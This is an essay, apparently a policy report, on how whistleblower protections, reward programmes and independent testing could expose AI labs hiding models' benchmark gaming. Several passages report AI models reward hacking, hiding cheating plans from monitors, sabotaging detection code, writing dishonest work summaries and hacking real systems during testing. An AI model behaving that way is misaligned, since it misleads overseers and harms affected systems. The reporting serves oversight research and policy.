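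Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, points to the timing of the dismissals. On 12 September, Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Two weeks later, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. The dismissals came two days after that. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but it could just reflect when the internal investigation ended.

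Even if OpenAI was right on the facts, its vague explanation may silence others. An employee deciding how much to tell METR now knows that a colleague lost his job over something he told METR, but not what it was, so the safest response is to say as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing the rule it says the three researchers broke, without discussing their cases.

### The exit agreements of 2024

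OpenAI once gave departing employees a direct financial reason to stay silent. In May 2024, Vox reported that the company had asked them to sign agreements never to criticize it. Those who refused could lose all the shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused anyway.

Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to do so. He may have signed them without reading them closely, as executives often do. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

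Many companies pay departing staff extra in return for a promise not to criticize them. OpenAI's agreements were unusual because staff could lose pay they had already earned. The agreements covered criticism of every kind, and no public evidence links them to a particular case of reward hacking, but they would have discouraged former employees from describing one.

OpenAI has also looked for employees who talk to the press. According to AIWI, its security staff used a custom version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents to work out who could have known the information in a news story. The claim comes from a single anonymous source. Any company may investigate leaks, but an employee who reads about such a tool has less reason to trust a journalist's promise of anonymity.

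### The dispute over economic research

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing research on AI's economic harms, such as lost jobs, and that at least two employees had quit over it. One was Tom Cunningham, a data scientist now at METR. He wrote in a parting message that the economic research team was more or less serving as OpenAI's advocacy arm, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. The team's chief economist reported to the executive in charge of public affairs. The team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

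OpenAI told WIRED that the team carries out rigorous analysis. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in an internal memo that because the company puts AI into the world, it should build solutions as well as publish research about problems. That aim is reasonable, but it does not explain why a study of job losses should wait for a solution.

AIWI lists the case under the heading "OpenAI suppressed economic research", which goes further than the evidence. Gizmodo's account does not identify a finished study that OpenAI refused to release. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research until he left in 2024, also complained about limits on publishing, but he blamed them partly on the company's fame, which meant many people reviewed everything it published.

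A company can mislead without blocking any study. Suppose its economists begin ten projects, five that would find benefits and five that would find harm. If managers give the first five more staff and quicker approval, readers will get the wrong impression even if every published result is correct. Employees may also learn which questions to avoid, in which case managers don't need to reject anything.

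### Other labs

Google DeepMind has faced a similar complaint. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened its review of research papers, and that staff thought it was reluctant to release work that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors'. Google DeepMind said its policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A need to protect commercial secrets could explain delaying a paper about a new method, but not a paper about Gemini's weaknesses.

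Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some agreements with departing employees. In July 2024 a co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that using these terms conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic was removing them. He said this after OpenAI's agreements caused a scandal, so Anthropic may have been responding to pressure.

Within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The New York Times story that 杨 summarizes also names Google. OpenAI's admission gave the other labs more reason to disclose, because the second company to confess attracts less blame than the first, and outsiders had started looking for traces of agents. It may also have prompted the other labs to search their own records for the first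 time.

AIWI's list describes 16 cases that anonymous insiders revealed between March 2025 and February 2026. Seven concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic, and none concerns Google. These numbers cannot be used to rank the companies, because AIWI selected the cases and journalists may have better sources at some labs than at others. Many of the cases also don't involve a system gaming its objective. The Anthropic case, for example, was a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI.

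The clearest parallels to Wells Fargo are at xAI and Meta. Former employees of X and xAI said that safety staff had repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could produce child sexual abuse material, while Elon Musk pushed to increase the number of seconds users spent on the product. If they are right, managers kept pursuing the metric after hearing that a system was causing serious harm. At Meta, anonymous engineers supported the complaint that the company had entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 on a public leaderboard.

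### What labs publish about their own models' cheating

AI labs have also voluntarily published a great deal about reward hacking. A decade ago, OpenAI described an agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a model in training had learned to pass tests by quitting the program before the tests could run. They also warned other labs that punishing a model for planning to cheat can teach it to hide its plans.

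In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a research model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its products. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways the researchers had not trained it to. When they asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

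Labs have several reasons to publish such work. Publishing helps them recruit researchers, who want credit for their discoveries. Other labs can use the remedies, and regulators may trust a company that describes its own failures. Customers who use coding agents will see some of the cheating anyway. Alarming findings can also serve as advertising, because they suggest that a model is powerful.

Revealing most of these findings probably cost the labs little money, because they concerned a boat-racing game, a research model that nobody can buy, or a loophole that engineers had already closed. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen. A lab could publish hundreds of findings like these and still hide the few that would hurt its sales.

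### Findings about a product on sale

System cards are a better test of whether labs disclose problems with profitable systems, because they describe models that customers can buy. When Anthropic disclosed the faulty training tasks behind Claude Fable 5.1, customers learned about a flaw in a model they were paying for. The disclosure probably did Anthropic little harm, since it also reported that the model very rarely bypassed restrictions when used inside the company.

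Labs often publish unfavorable figures about a model once they have a better one to sell. OpenAI published GPT-5.6 Sol's high rate of going beyond its authorized target when it introduced GPT-6 Astra, which scored zero. Anthropic published a high figure for dishonest coding summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6 beside a much lower one for Claude Fable 5. These comparisons help buyers, but they also turn a defect in the old product into a reason to upgrade. OpenAI built its test only after the July break-in, so it could not have published Sol's result much earlier. In other cases, an investigator would want to know when the lab first measured the bad figure. If a lab had the figure in March but published it in June, for example, customers would have relied on the old model for three months without the warning.

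Some disclosures did concern a current product. OpenAI admitted within days that its GPT-4o update was a mistake. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's written reasoning was much less useful for detecting misbehaviour than that of earlier models. This alarmed safety researchers but probably mattered less to customers, who pay for the model's answers. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, by then on sale, had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. It said that an unreleased model had done most of the damage and that its product safeguards could make such behaviour more than 100 times rarer.

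The strongest evidence in OpenAI's favour is that it delayed its own products. After the break-in, it paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Around the start of October, it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed its safety tests, according to Constantin. A company that cared only about revenue could have launched the model and explained away the results, as Wells Fargo's managers did with their dismissal figures.

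However, OpenAI made these decisions while state attorneys general, members of Congress and European officials were watching it closely. It may have acted out of concern for safety, or because launching an unsafe model had become too risky for the business. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to sell shares to the public, which raises the financial cost of disclosing a damaging finding, and also of hiding one if investors later find out.

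The public record contains no clear case of a lab discovering that a best-selling model owed its advertised score to cheating, and then disclosing it when outsiders could not have found out. No lab has been proven to have hidden such a discovery either, but if one had done so successfully, only its own employees would know.

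## Paying and protecting whistleblowers

Governments have two main ways to get such employees to talk. They can protect whistleblowers by making companies compensate anyone they punish for reporting, or they can pay them for what they know. The employee in the earlier example stayed silent because reporting was worth $10,000 to her on average but would cost her $15,000 in expected lost earnings. If the law let her recover half of the earnings she lost if dismissed, the expected cost would fall to $7,500 and she would report. She would also report if she had a 5 percent chance of a $140,000 reward, which would raise the value of reporting to $17,000.

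The United States has paid whistleblowers since the Civil War, so researchers have been able to measure the effects of rewards. The newer laws for AI staff offer protection but no rewards.

### How a qui tam suit works

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 because suppliers were cheating the Union Army. Its qui tam rule lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. Most who sue are employees of the company, but suppliers, customers and shareholders can sue too. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, describe the steps:

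1. The whistleblower files a complaint with a federal court, which keeps it secret from the company.
2. The Justice Department investigates. It has 60 days but can ask for six-month extensions, and most cases stay secret for about two years.
3. The department decides whether to join the case, as it does about a quarter of the time. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone.
4. The company settles or fights the case in court.
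5. If the government recovers money, the whistleblower receives 15 to 25 percent of it, or 25 to 30 percent if the department did not join.

Suppose a software company charges a federal agency $20 million for a program and hides tests showing that it does only half of what the contract promises. If a court puts the government's loss at $10 million, the company must pay three times that, plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee who brought the suit with the Justice Department's help would receive at least $4.5 million.

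The department's decision whether to join a case matters a great deal. Casey and Niblett's *Noise Reduction* cites a 2009 count in which 95 percent of the cases the department joined had produced a settlement or judgment for the government, compared with 6 percent of the others. Part of the gap must be due to the department choosing strong cases.

The Act bars suits that copy an earlier one or repeat public information, which gives employees a reason to file quickly. Without these bars, an employee might wait for the damages to grow, because they receive a share of them.

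### How the securities regulator pays for tips

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, runs a simpler programme under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Anyone can send it a tip about a breach of securities law. The SEC then decides whether to investigate, whether to bring a case and whether the tip deserves an award. If the penalties exceed $1 million, the whistleblower can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. For example, a Brazilian surgeon reported kickbacks at Zimmer Biomet, a maker of medical devices, first to the company and then to the SEC. The company paid a $30 million penalty and the surgeon received $4.5 million, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*

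In its first ten years, the SEC's whistleblower programme received more than 52,000 tips and paid 214 people, or about one for every 240 tips. Some of those tips may have earned awards later, because cases take years. But the SEC awarded only $60 million in the 2025 financial year, a steep fall that the law firm Debevoise attributes partly to closer scrutiny of claims (*Preparing for AI Whistleblowers*, 2026).

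### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with shareholder lawsuits and dropped those that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. They then read roughly 800 news articles per case to find out who had first revealed the fraud. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive the media called the whistleblower.

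In 152 of the cases, the fraud came out through someone other than the company's own management or board.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| News media | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |
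| Shareholders | 3% |
| Lawyers for shareholders | 3% |

Among the corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, employees exposed 41 percent of those in health care and 14 percent of those in other industries. The US government pays for much of the country's health care, so employees there can often bring a qui tam suit, which lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues concluded that the prospect of a reward gets people to come forward.

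The difference remained after adjustment for other features of the industries, but it rests on few cases. The percentages imply roughly 17 health-care frauds, seven of them exposed by employees. If three of those seven employees had kept quiet and someone else had exposed the frauds, the share exposed by employees would have been 24 percent.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned retaliation against employees who report fraud at listed companies but offered them no reward. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the law led more employees to expose fraud, though they had little more than two years of data after it passed. Of the whistleblowing employees in the study who gave their names, 82 percent said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

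### What larger rewards do

Comparing industries cannot separate the effect of rewards from the other ways health care differs. Dey and colleagues found a better test in three appeals-court rulings, from 1994, 2002 and 2007, that made qui tam suits more lucrative in some parts of the country. The 2002 ruling, for instance, allowed damages to exceed the amount in the original complaint. Using data on 5,138 suits, they compared changes in the affected courts with changes in the others.

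The rulings increased the number of suits by 6.9 percent. The Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer on the average investigation, and the share of cases it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3 percent. These results suggest that the extra suits were not mostly frivolous, contrary to critics' concern that rewards attract baseless claims from people hoping for a payout. If most had been frivolous, the department should have dismissed cases faster and settlements should have become rarer.

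One complication is that the 1994 ruling gave the department a new reason to join cases in the affected courts, whatever their quality. The ruling stopped it from vetoing settlements in cases it had not joined, so a whistleblower and a company could strike a deal at the government's expense. To check whether the department had simply become more active, Dey and colleagues looked at suits it brought on its own and found much smaller effects. But those suits involve no whistleblower who could strike a deal, so the check cannot rule out that the department joined more cases to prevent such deals.

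Many weak claims reach the courts. Fewer than 30 percent of the suits whose documents Dey and colleagues could read produced a settlement. Casey and Niblett explain in theory why the number of weak claims depends on what it costs to make one. Suppose a suit costs a whistleblower $100,000 and winning pays $1 million. Someone with a 40 percent chance of winning will sue, but someone with a 5 percent chance will not, because their expected reward is only $50,000. If the reward rises to $3 million, the second person expects $150,000 and sues too. Investigators then have to sort through more bad cases to find the good ones, and companies may get away with more fraud.

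The increases that Dey and colleagues studied were evidently too small to do this. The SEC has a bigger problem because sending it a tip costs almost nothing.

### Whether rewards draw people away from internal channels

Companies also object that employees hoping for a reward will go straight to the government, when a manager could have fixed the problem sooner. Dey and colleagues found that larger rewards did not reduce the share of employees who first reported the problem inside the company. Their estimate makes a fall of more than 1.5 percentage points unlikely.

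Just over half of the employees in the sample had reported internally before suing. Of these, 60 percent said their company had ignored them, 10 percent said it had tried to cover up the problem, and only 6 percent said it had opened an investigation. These figures come from people who were suing their companies, and problems that a company fixes seldom lead to a lawsuit. Still, it is hard to argue that these employees should have given their managers more of a chance.

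Staff at technology companies seem to behave similarly. Most of the six named whistleblowers whose cases AIWI has published raised their concerns internally before taking them outside the company.

Debevoise expects a newer Justice Department programme to discourage employees from reporting to their company first. Since 2024 the programme has paid only for information that the government does not already have, so employees who go to the company first could lose the reward if the company tells the department before they do. That is plausible, but the False Claims Act also rewards people for reporting quickly, and larger rewards under it did not discourage internal reporting.

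### What happens to the people who report

Dey and colleagues identified about 1,600 employee whistleblowers from court documents and ran background checks on up to 1,168 of them. They compared each with a colleague of the same sex and similar age who had held a similar job at the same company. One, five and ten years after filing, the whistleblowers' annual income was 7.3 to 8.6 percent lower, a loss of $5,500 to $6,500. They were no more likely to go bankrupt, and their rates of divorce and legal trouble were not meaningfully different.

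Public records do not show salaries, so the study estimated each person's income from the median income of the neighbourhood where they lived. Someone who took a large pay cut but did not move would appear to have lost nothing.

The researchers also found 89 whistleblowers on a professional networking site. They took about a year on average to find another job. The new job was at least as good as the old one for 52 percent and worse for 10 percent, while 21 percent had become self-employed. People whose careers never recovered may not keep such a profile, so these results are probably too favourable.

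Dey and colleagues compared these losses with an expected reward of about $140,000, which they calculated by multiplying an 18.5 percent chance of a settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a 20 percent share. That would replace about 21 years of lost income at $6,500 a year. But more than four in five whistleblowers receive nothing, and those who win wait four years on average. Rewards therefore compensate whistleblowers as a group but leave most of them worse off. More than a third of those who had first reported internally said the company had fired them.

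An AI researcher may have much more to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo risked almost $2 million in shares when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). An expected reward of $140,000 would not have made up for losing them.

### Fraud that rewards may prevent

Managers may not commit fraud if they fear that a well-paid informant will turn them in. Heemin Lee, an accounting researcher, looked for this effect using state false claims acts. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had acts that covered financial fraud. Under these acts, a whistleblower can sue on the state's behalf when a company cheats its shareholders and a state pension fund is one of them, because the state loses money. Companies therefore became exposed to these lawsuits at different times, depending on which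 states' pension funds held their shares.

Lee found that the threat of whistleblowing reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7 percent. Lee and Philip Berger later used the same state laws to test the SEC's programme. Companies that already faced state whistleblowers had less reason to change when the programme began in 2011, so they served as a comparison group. Berger and Lee report that the probability of fraud fell by 12 to 22 percent among companies new to the threat, relative to that group. State laws had more effect where they offered whistleblowers stronger financial incentives.

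These percentage reductions apply to a fairly small number. Berger and Lee cite an estimate that 11.2 percent of large listed companies are committing fraud at any time. A 17 percent reduction, the middle of their range, would lower that to about 9.3 percent.

Nobody can count undetected frauds, so both studies estimated them from warning signs in company accounts, such as unusually high accruals (income or costs that a company books before cash changes hands). A drop in these signs could mean that managers stopped cheating or that they learned to produce accounts that look less suspicious. Auditors' fees could have helped settle this, because auditors charge less when they think fraud is unlikely. Lee's first study found that fees fell by 5 percent under the state laws, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*, but the later study found no significant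 effect.

### Internal reporting systems

A company can also make it easier for employees to report problems internally. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports made by employees of more than 1,000 listed companies through hotlines and similar systems. In an earlier draft, which they describe in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), they found that companies whose employees used these systems more had fewer lawsuits afterwards. An increase in use of one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average company and one in the top sixth, was associated with 6.9 percent fewer lawsuits and 20.4 percent lower settlement costs over the next three years.

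Stubben and Welch think the reports help managers deal with problems early. It is also possible that well-run companies both encourage reports and get into less trouble. Their data give this second explanation some support, since companies whose managers were harder for shareholders to remove used the systems less.

Reports do no good if managers misread them, as managers at Wells Fargo did, or discourage them. Some executives told Stubben and Welch that their goal was to receive no reports, according to an article on the website of NAVEX Global (2018), which sells hotlines. A manager can meet that goal by not telling employees that the hotline exists, which would also be gaming a metric. In the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues studied, only 2 to 4 percent of internal reports went through a hotline. Employees mostly told their supervisor or top management.

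### An engineer who finds a gamed benchmark

Suppose an engineer in California tests models for a large AI lab. She finds that the lab's best-selling model got much of its advertised coding score by looking up the answers. Her manager tells her to leave it alone. She does not know whether the model also cheats on the lab's safety tests, and the lab has not clearly broken any law.

| Rule | Does it protect her if only the coding score is wrong? | Does it protect her if safety tests are wrong too? |
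|---|---|---|
| California law, including SB 53 | Only if she reasonably believes the lab broke a law | Probably, if the tests concern catastrophic risk |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | No, because her contract is American | No, for the same reason |
| Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Only if she can point to a serious danger or a broken law | Probably |
| The lab's own policy | The lab decides | The lab decides |

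None of these would pay her anything.

#### California

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. They can report it to a government agency or to someone in the company with authority over them. The engineer might argue that the lab is misleading its customers by advertising the score. If her belief was reasonable, she would be protected even if the advertising turned out to be legal. But the lab could answer that it published exactly the score the test gave.

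SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, also protects some reports about dangers that break no law. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and that it is not yet clear how broadly courts will read that phrase. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The risk must also arise in one of a few listed ways, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, so an inflated coding score falls far short of the threshold.

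The engineer is in a much better position if the model also cheats on tests for these dangers. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks, except reasonable statements made in good faith (AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025)). The lab could rely on that exception until she reported the cheating, but less easily if it kept publishing the same results afterward. Employees in any job can report this kind of violation.

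Her protection may therefore depend on whether the safety tests are sound. She does not know this yet, and to find out she would have to do the investigation her manager has told her not to do.

SB 53 also makes large developers set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. *California § 1107.1* (Counsel Stack, 2025) requires the developer to give monthly updates to the person who made a report. At least once a quarter, the developer must also share the reports with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. A similar duty would have made it harder for Wells Fargo's executives to keep the scale of the cheating from the board.

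If the lab dismissed the engineer for a protected report, she would have to show that the report contributed to the decision. The lab would then have to prove, to a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. She could recover her legal costs and ask a court to block the dismissal during the case. The state's fine is at most $10,000, which is 0.002 percent of $500 million, the annual revenue above which a developer counts as large.

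A contractor doing the same work would have none of these rights. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections late in its passage, according to the California State Assembly, although labs often hire them to test models for safety.

#### Europe

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has explicitly covered breaches of its AI Act. The directive protects employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff, as Koivula and Koch explain in a guide for whistleblowers. It also covers attempts to get round the purpose of a law while obeying its wording. If neither the company nor the authorities respond properly within three months, a whistleblower can in principle go to the press and remain protected. SB 53 does not protect whistleblowers who go to the press.

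These rights belong to people whose working relationship falls under EU law, so an engineer at the same lab's Dublin office would have them. She could probably report gamed safety tests, because the AI Act requires companies to evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models for serious risks. It is less certain that she could report the coding score, though the directive also covers consumer protection, which might help if the lab advertised the score to the public. Koivula and Koch also find it unclear whether the directive covers risks from a model that a lab uses only internally.

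The engineer in California could still send evidence to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is open to anyone with a professional connection to the maker of a general-purpose model, and users can answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office promises to say within 14 working days whether it can handle a case, and to report what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

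Since August the EU's AI Office has also had formal powers to investigate companies, although it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). An official who has read a whistleblower's report would know which test results to ask about, even in one of these dialogues. But if only three people at the lab have seen the finding, the lab will soon work out who reported it, even if she did so anonymously.

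#### The proposed American law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Neither version had become law by August. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, consider the Act the best proposal so far.

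The proposal would protect people who report violations of the law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Unlike SB 53, it sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. It would also cover contractors and stop labs from forcing disputes into private arbitration.

The engineer would benefit if she could name a danger. If hospitals were using the model to write software for drug pumps, for instance, the inflated score could hide how often that software was likely to fail. If customers were only paying too much for a mediocre coding assistant, she would again need to find a law the lab had broken.

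#### The labs' own policies

OpenAI updated its policy for handling whistleblower complaints after Anthropic had taken similar steps, according to The Information. Both companies had previously lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies, one of them sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

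A lab's policy could help the engineer more than any of these laws, because a company can promise to investigate gaming that breaks no law. However, the promise is interpreted by employees of the company that profits from the score. After OpenAI's disputed dismissals of October 2026, an employee cannot be sure how a company will apply its policy to her.

#### Who might pay her

The older reward laws could still apply if the false score cost money to a victim they cover, such as the federal government. The cyclist Floyd Landis brought a qui tam suit against his former teammate Lance Armstrong because the US Postal Service had sponsored their team under contracts that banned doping. Similarly, a lab might have made a false claim if it sold its model to a federal agency under a contract in which it knowingly gave false assurances about the test results. The engineer could then sue and keep a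 share of any money the government recovered.

She could also go to the SEC if the lab had used the score to attract investors. An SEC rule forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency, so she could do this even if she had signed one. Debevoise reports that the SEC has made pursuing false claims about AI a priority but, under its current leadership, had brought only one AI-related fraud case by March 2026.

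If the lab sells the model only to private customers and has told its investors nothing about the score, neither programme will pay her, no matter how many customers the lab has misled. She would also get nothing if her warning led the lab to fix a dangerous model in time, because there would be no fine to share.

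## Measurement that the company does not control

The engineer who found the gamed benchmark would not need a reward, or much protection, if someone outside the lab could find the problem independently. An outsider can test the model on new coding tasks without leaked documents, and the engineer's manager would have no employee to punish for exposing the problem.

In the hide-or-disclose model, outside tests raise p, the chance that someone catches a company hiding a problem. The invented company in that example gained from hiding if p was below 40 percent. Suppose only its employees might expose the problem, with a 20 percent chance of doing so. The company then does better to hide it. If independent testers also have a separate 40 percent chance of finding the problem, the chance that both groups miss it is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percent. That raises p to 52 percent, so the company does better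 to disclose, even though its employees are no more likely to expose the problem than before.

### Three diesel cars in California

The tests that exposed Volkswagen began as an attempt to show that diesel cars could be clean. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, wanted to convince European lawmakers that carmakers could meet strict limits on nitrogen oxides. It planned to test diesels sold in the United States, where the limits were tighter. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recount in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* that the ICCT asked for proposals in November 2012, and a team at West Virginia University won the work with a grant of $69,387.

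For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) put portable instruments in three cars and measured the exhaust on five Californian routes, which covered a highway, three city centres and a mountain road. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the cars went through the standard laboratory test as well.

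| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About half the legal limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | No laboratory result | At or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit on the mountain road |

The Jetta therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. A cold engine could not explain this, because the road tests began with the engine warm, which should have lowered emissions. Faulty instruments were also an unlikely cause, since the team had run the portable equipment alongside the laboratory's on the Passat. The BMW showed that a diesel could meet the limit in ordinary driving, though its result on the mountain road showed that hills do raise emissions.

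The results reached regulators partly by luck. The team had planned to test in West Virginia and Florida but moved to southern California, where it could find suitable cars. The California Air Resources Board let the team use its laboratory in El Monte, so the regulator's equipment produced half of the comparison. The team presented the data at a workshop in March 2014 and delivered its report in May. In their summary, Thompson and colleagues called the cars Vehicles A, B and C, accused nobody of cheating and warned against generalizing from three vehicles. CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions centre, says that "serendipity played a major role" and that the California board "carried the torch" afterwards. The Environmental Protection Agency credited the study with raising the first questions, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*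 (2015).

The researchers did not need Volkswagen's permission to test its cars, because anyone can borrow one. But their instruments could show only that the emissions were too high, not the reason. Volkswagen continued to conceal the cause for almost 18 months, until a regulator with the power to refuse certificates got it to admit what it had done.

### Europe's road tests

European regulators responded by requiring cars to pass an official test on public roads, measured with portable instruments. The rule has applied to new car models in the European Union since September 2017 and to all new cars since September 2019. The test takes 90 to 120 minutes and includes city, country and motorway driving. Traffic makes every drive different, so software can no longer recognize a test by its pattern of speeds.

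The laboratory limit for diesels stayed at 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. On the road, regulators at first accepted up to 2.1 times that limit (168 milligrams), and from 2020 they began reducing this to 1.43 times (114 milligrams).

Measured emissions fell sharply. In 2017 Germany's Federal Environment Agency reported that diesels certified under the existing Euro 6 standard emitted an average of 507 milligrams per kilometre on the road, more than six times the laboratory limit. In 2019 it reported an average of about 50 milligrams for the first diesels built to pass the road test. The second figure comes from a small number of early models, and carmakers were under unusual scrutiny after the scandal, so the test may not account for the whole drop. The rules also exclude some conditions, such as extreme cold, in which a carmaker could still let emissions rise.

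The European Union also changed who tests cars. A carmaker used to choose and pay the laboratory that tested its cars, and could shop around among national authorities for approval. It still pays for its initial tests, but since September 2020 the European Commission has been able to test cars itself, order recalls and fine a carmaker up to €30,000 per car.

### What happened when auditors stopped working for the polluter

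An auditor hired by the company it audits has a reason to report good news, because reporting a violation may lose it the client, while a false pass carries no penalty unless someone checks. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

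Gujarat required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The researchers and the regulator took 473 such factories and randomly chose about half for a new system, which ran for two years. It differed from the old one in three main ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so factories could not choose lenient ones.
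- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of measuring properly.
- Engineers returned to a random sample of factories soon after the audit and took the same measurements again.

In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also rechecked factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the rechecks showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

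Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same year were also more truthful under the new one, so the improvement came from the terms of the work and not from better auditors.

The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would make a typical factory cleaner than about 58 percent of those under the old system. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish. Honest reports might have reduced pollution much less if nobody had acted on them.

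The changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Random assignment alone might have failed if auditors could still save money by inventing readings, and so might rechecks if factories could still dismiss an honest auditor.

### What outsiders can test without a lab's permission

Once a model is on sale, an outsider can give it the equivalent of a road test. Suppose a lab advertises that its model solves 80 percent of the tasks in a public coding benchmark. A tester buys access as an ordinary customer and writes new tasks of the same difficulty, whose answers the model cannot look up. If the model solves only 55 percent of them, the lab should explain the gap of 25 percentage points.

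As with the Jetta, an evaluator cannot infer the cause from the gap alone. The new tasks may be harder than they look, and a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. Buying access also does not let an evaluator examine models that a lab uses only internally, or training logs in which engineers saw the cheating first. The evaluator needs the lab's cooperation for those, or a law that compels it.

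The table compares the terms of the reformed audits in Gujarat with three arrangements for AI.

| | Gujarat's reformed audits | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 2026 | White House accord | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Random assignment | OpenAI | Each company | The European Commission |
| Who pays | A central pool | No fee, but OpenAI gave free use of its models | Each company | The Commission |
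| Who checks the work | Engineers, at random | No outside recheck in the published terms | Not specified | Courts can review fines |
| What the evaluator may see | The factory's emissions | Data that OpenAI supplied, and its staff | Not specified | Documents, the model and its source code |
| Who gets the findings | The regulator | The public, after OpenAI's redactions | A committee of the company's board | The Commission, bound to protect trade secrets |

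### Six days at OpenAI

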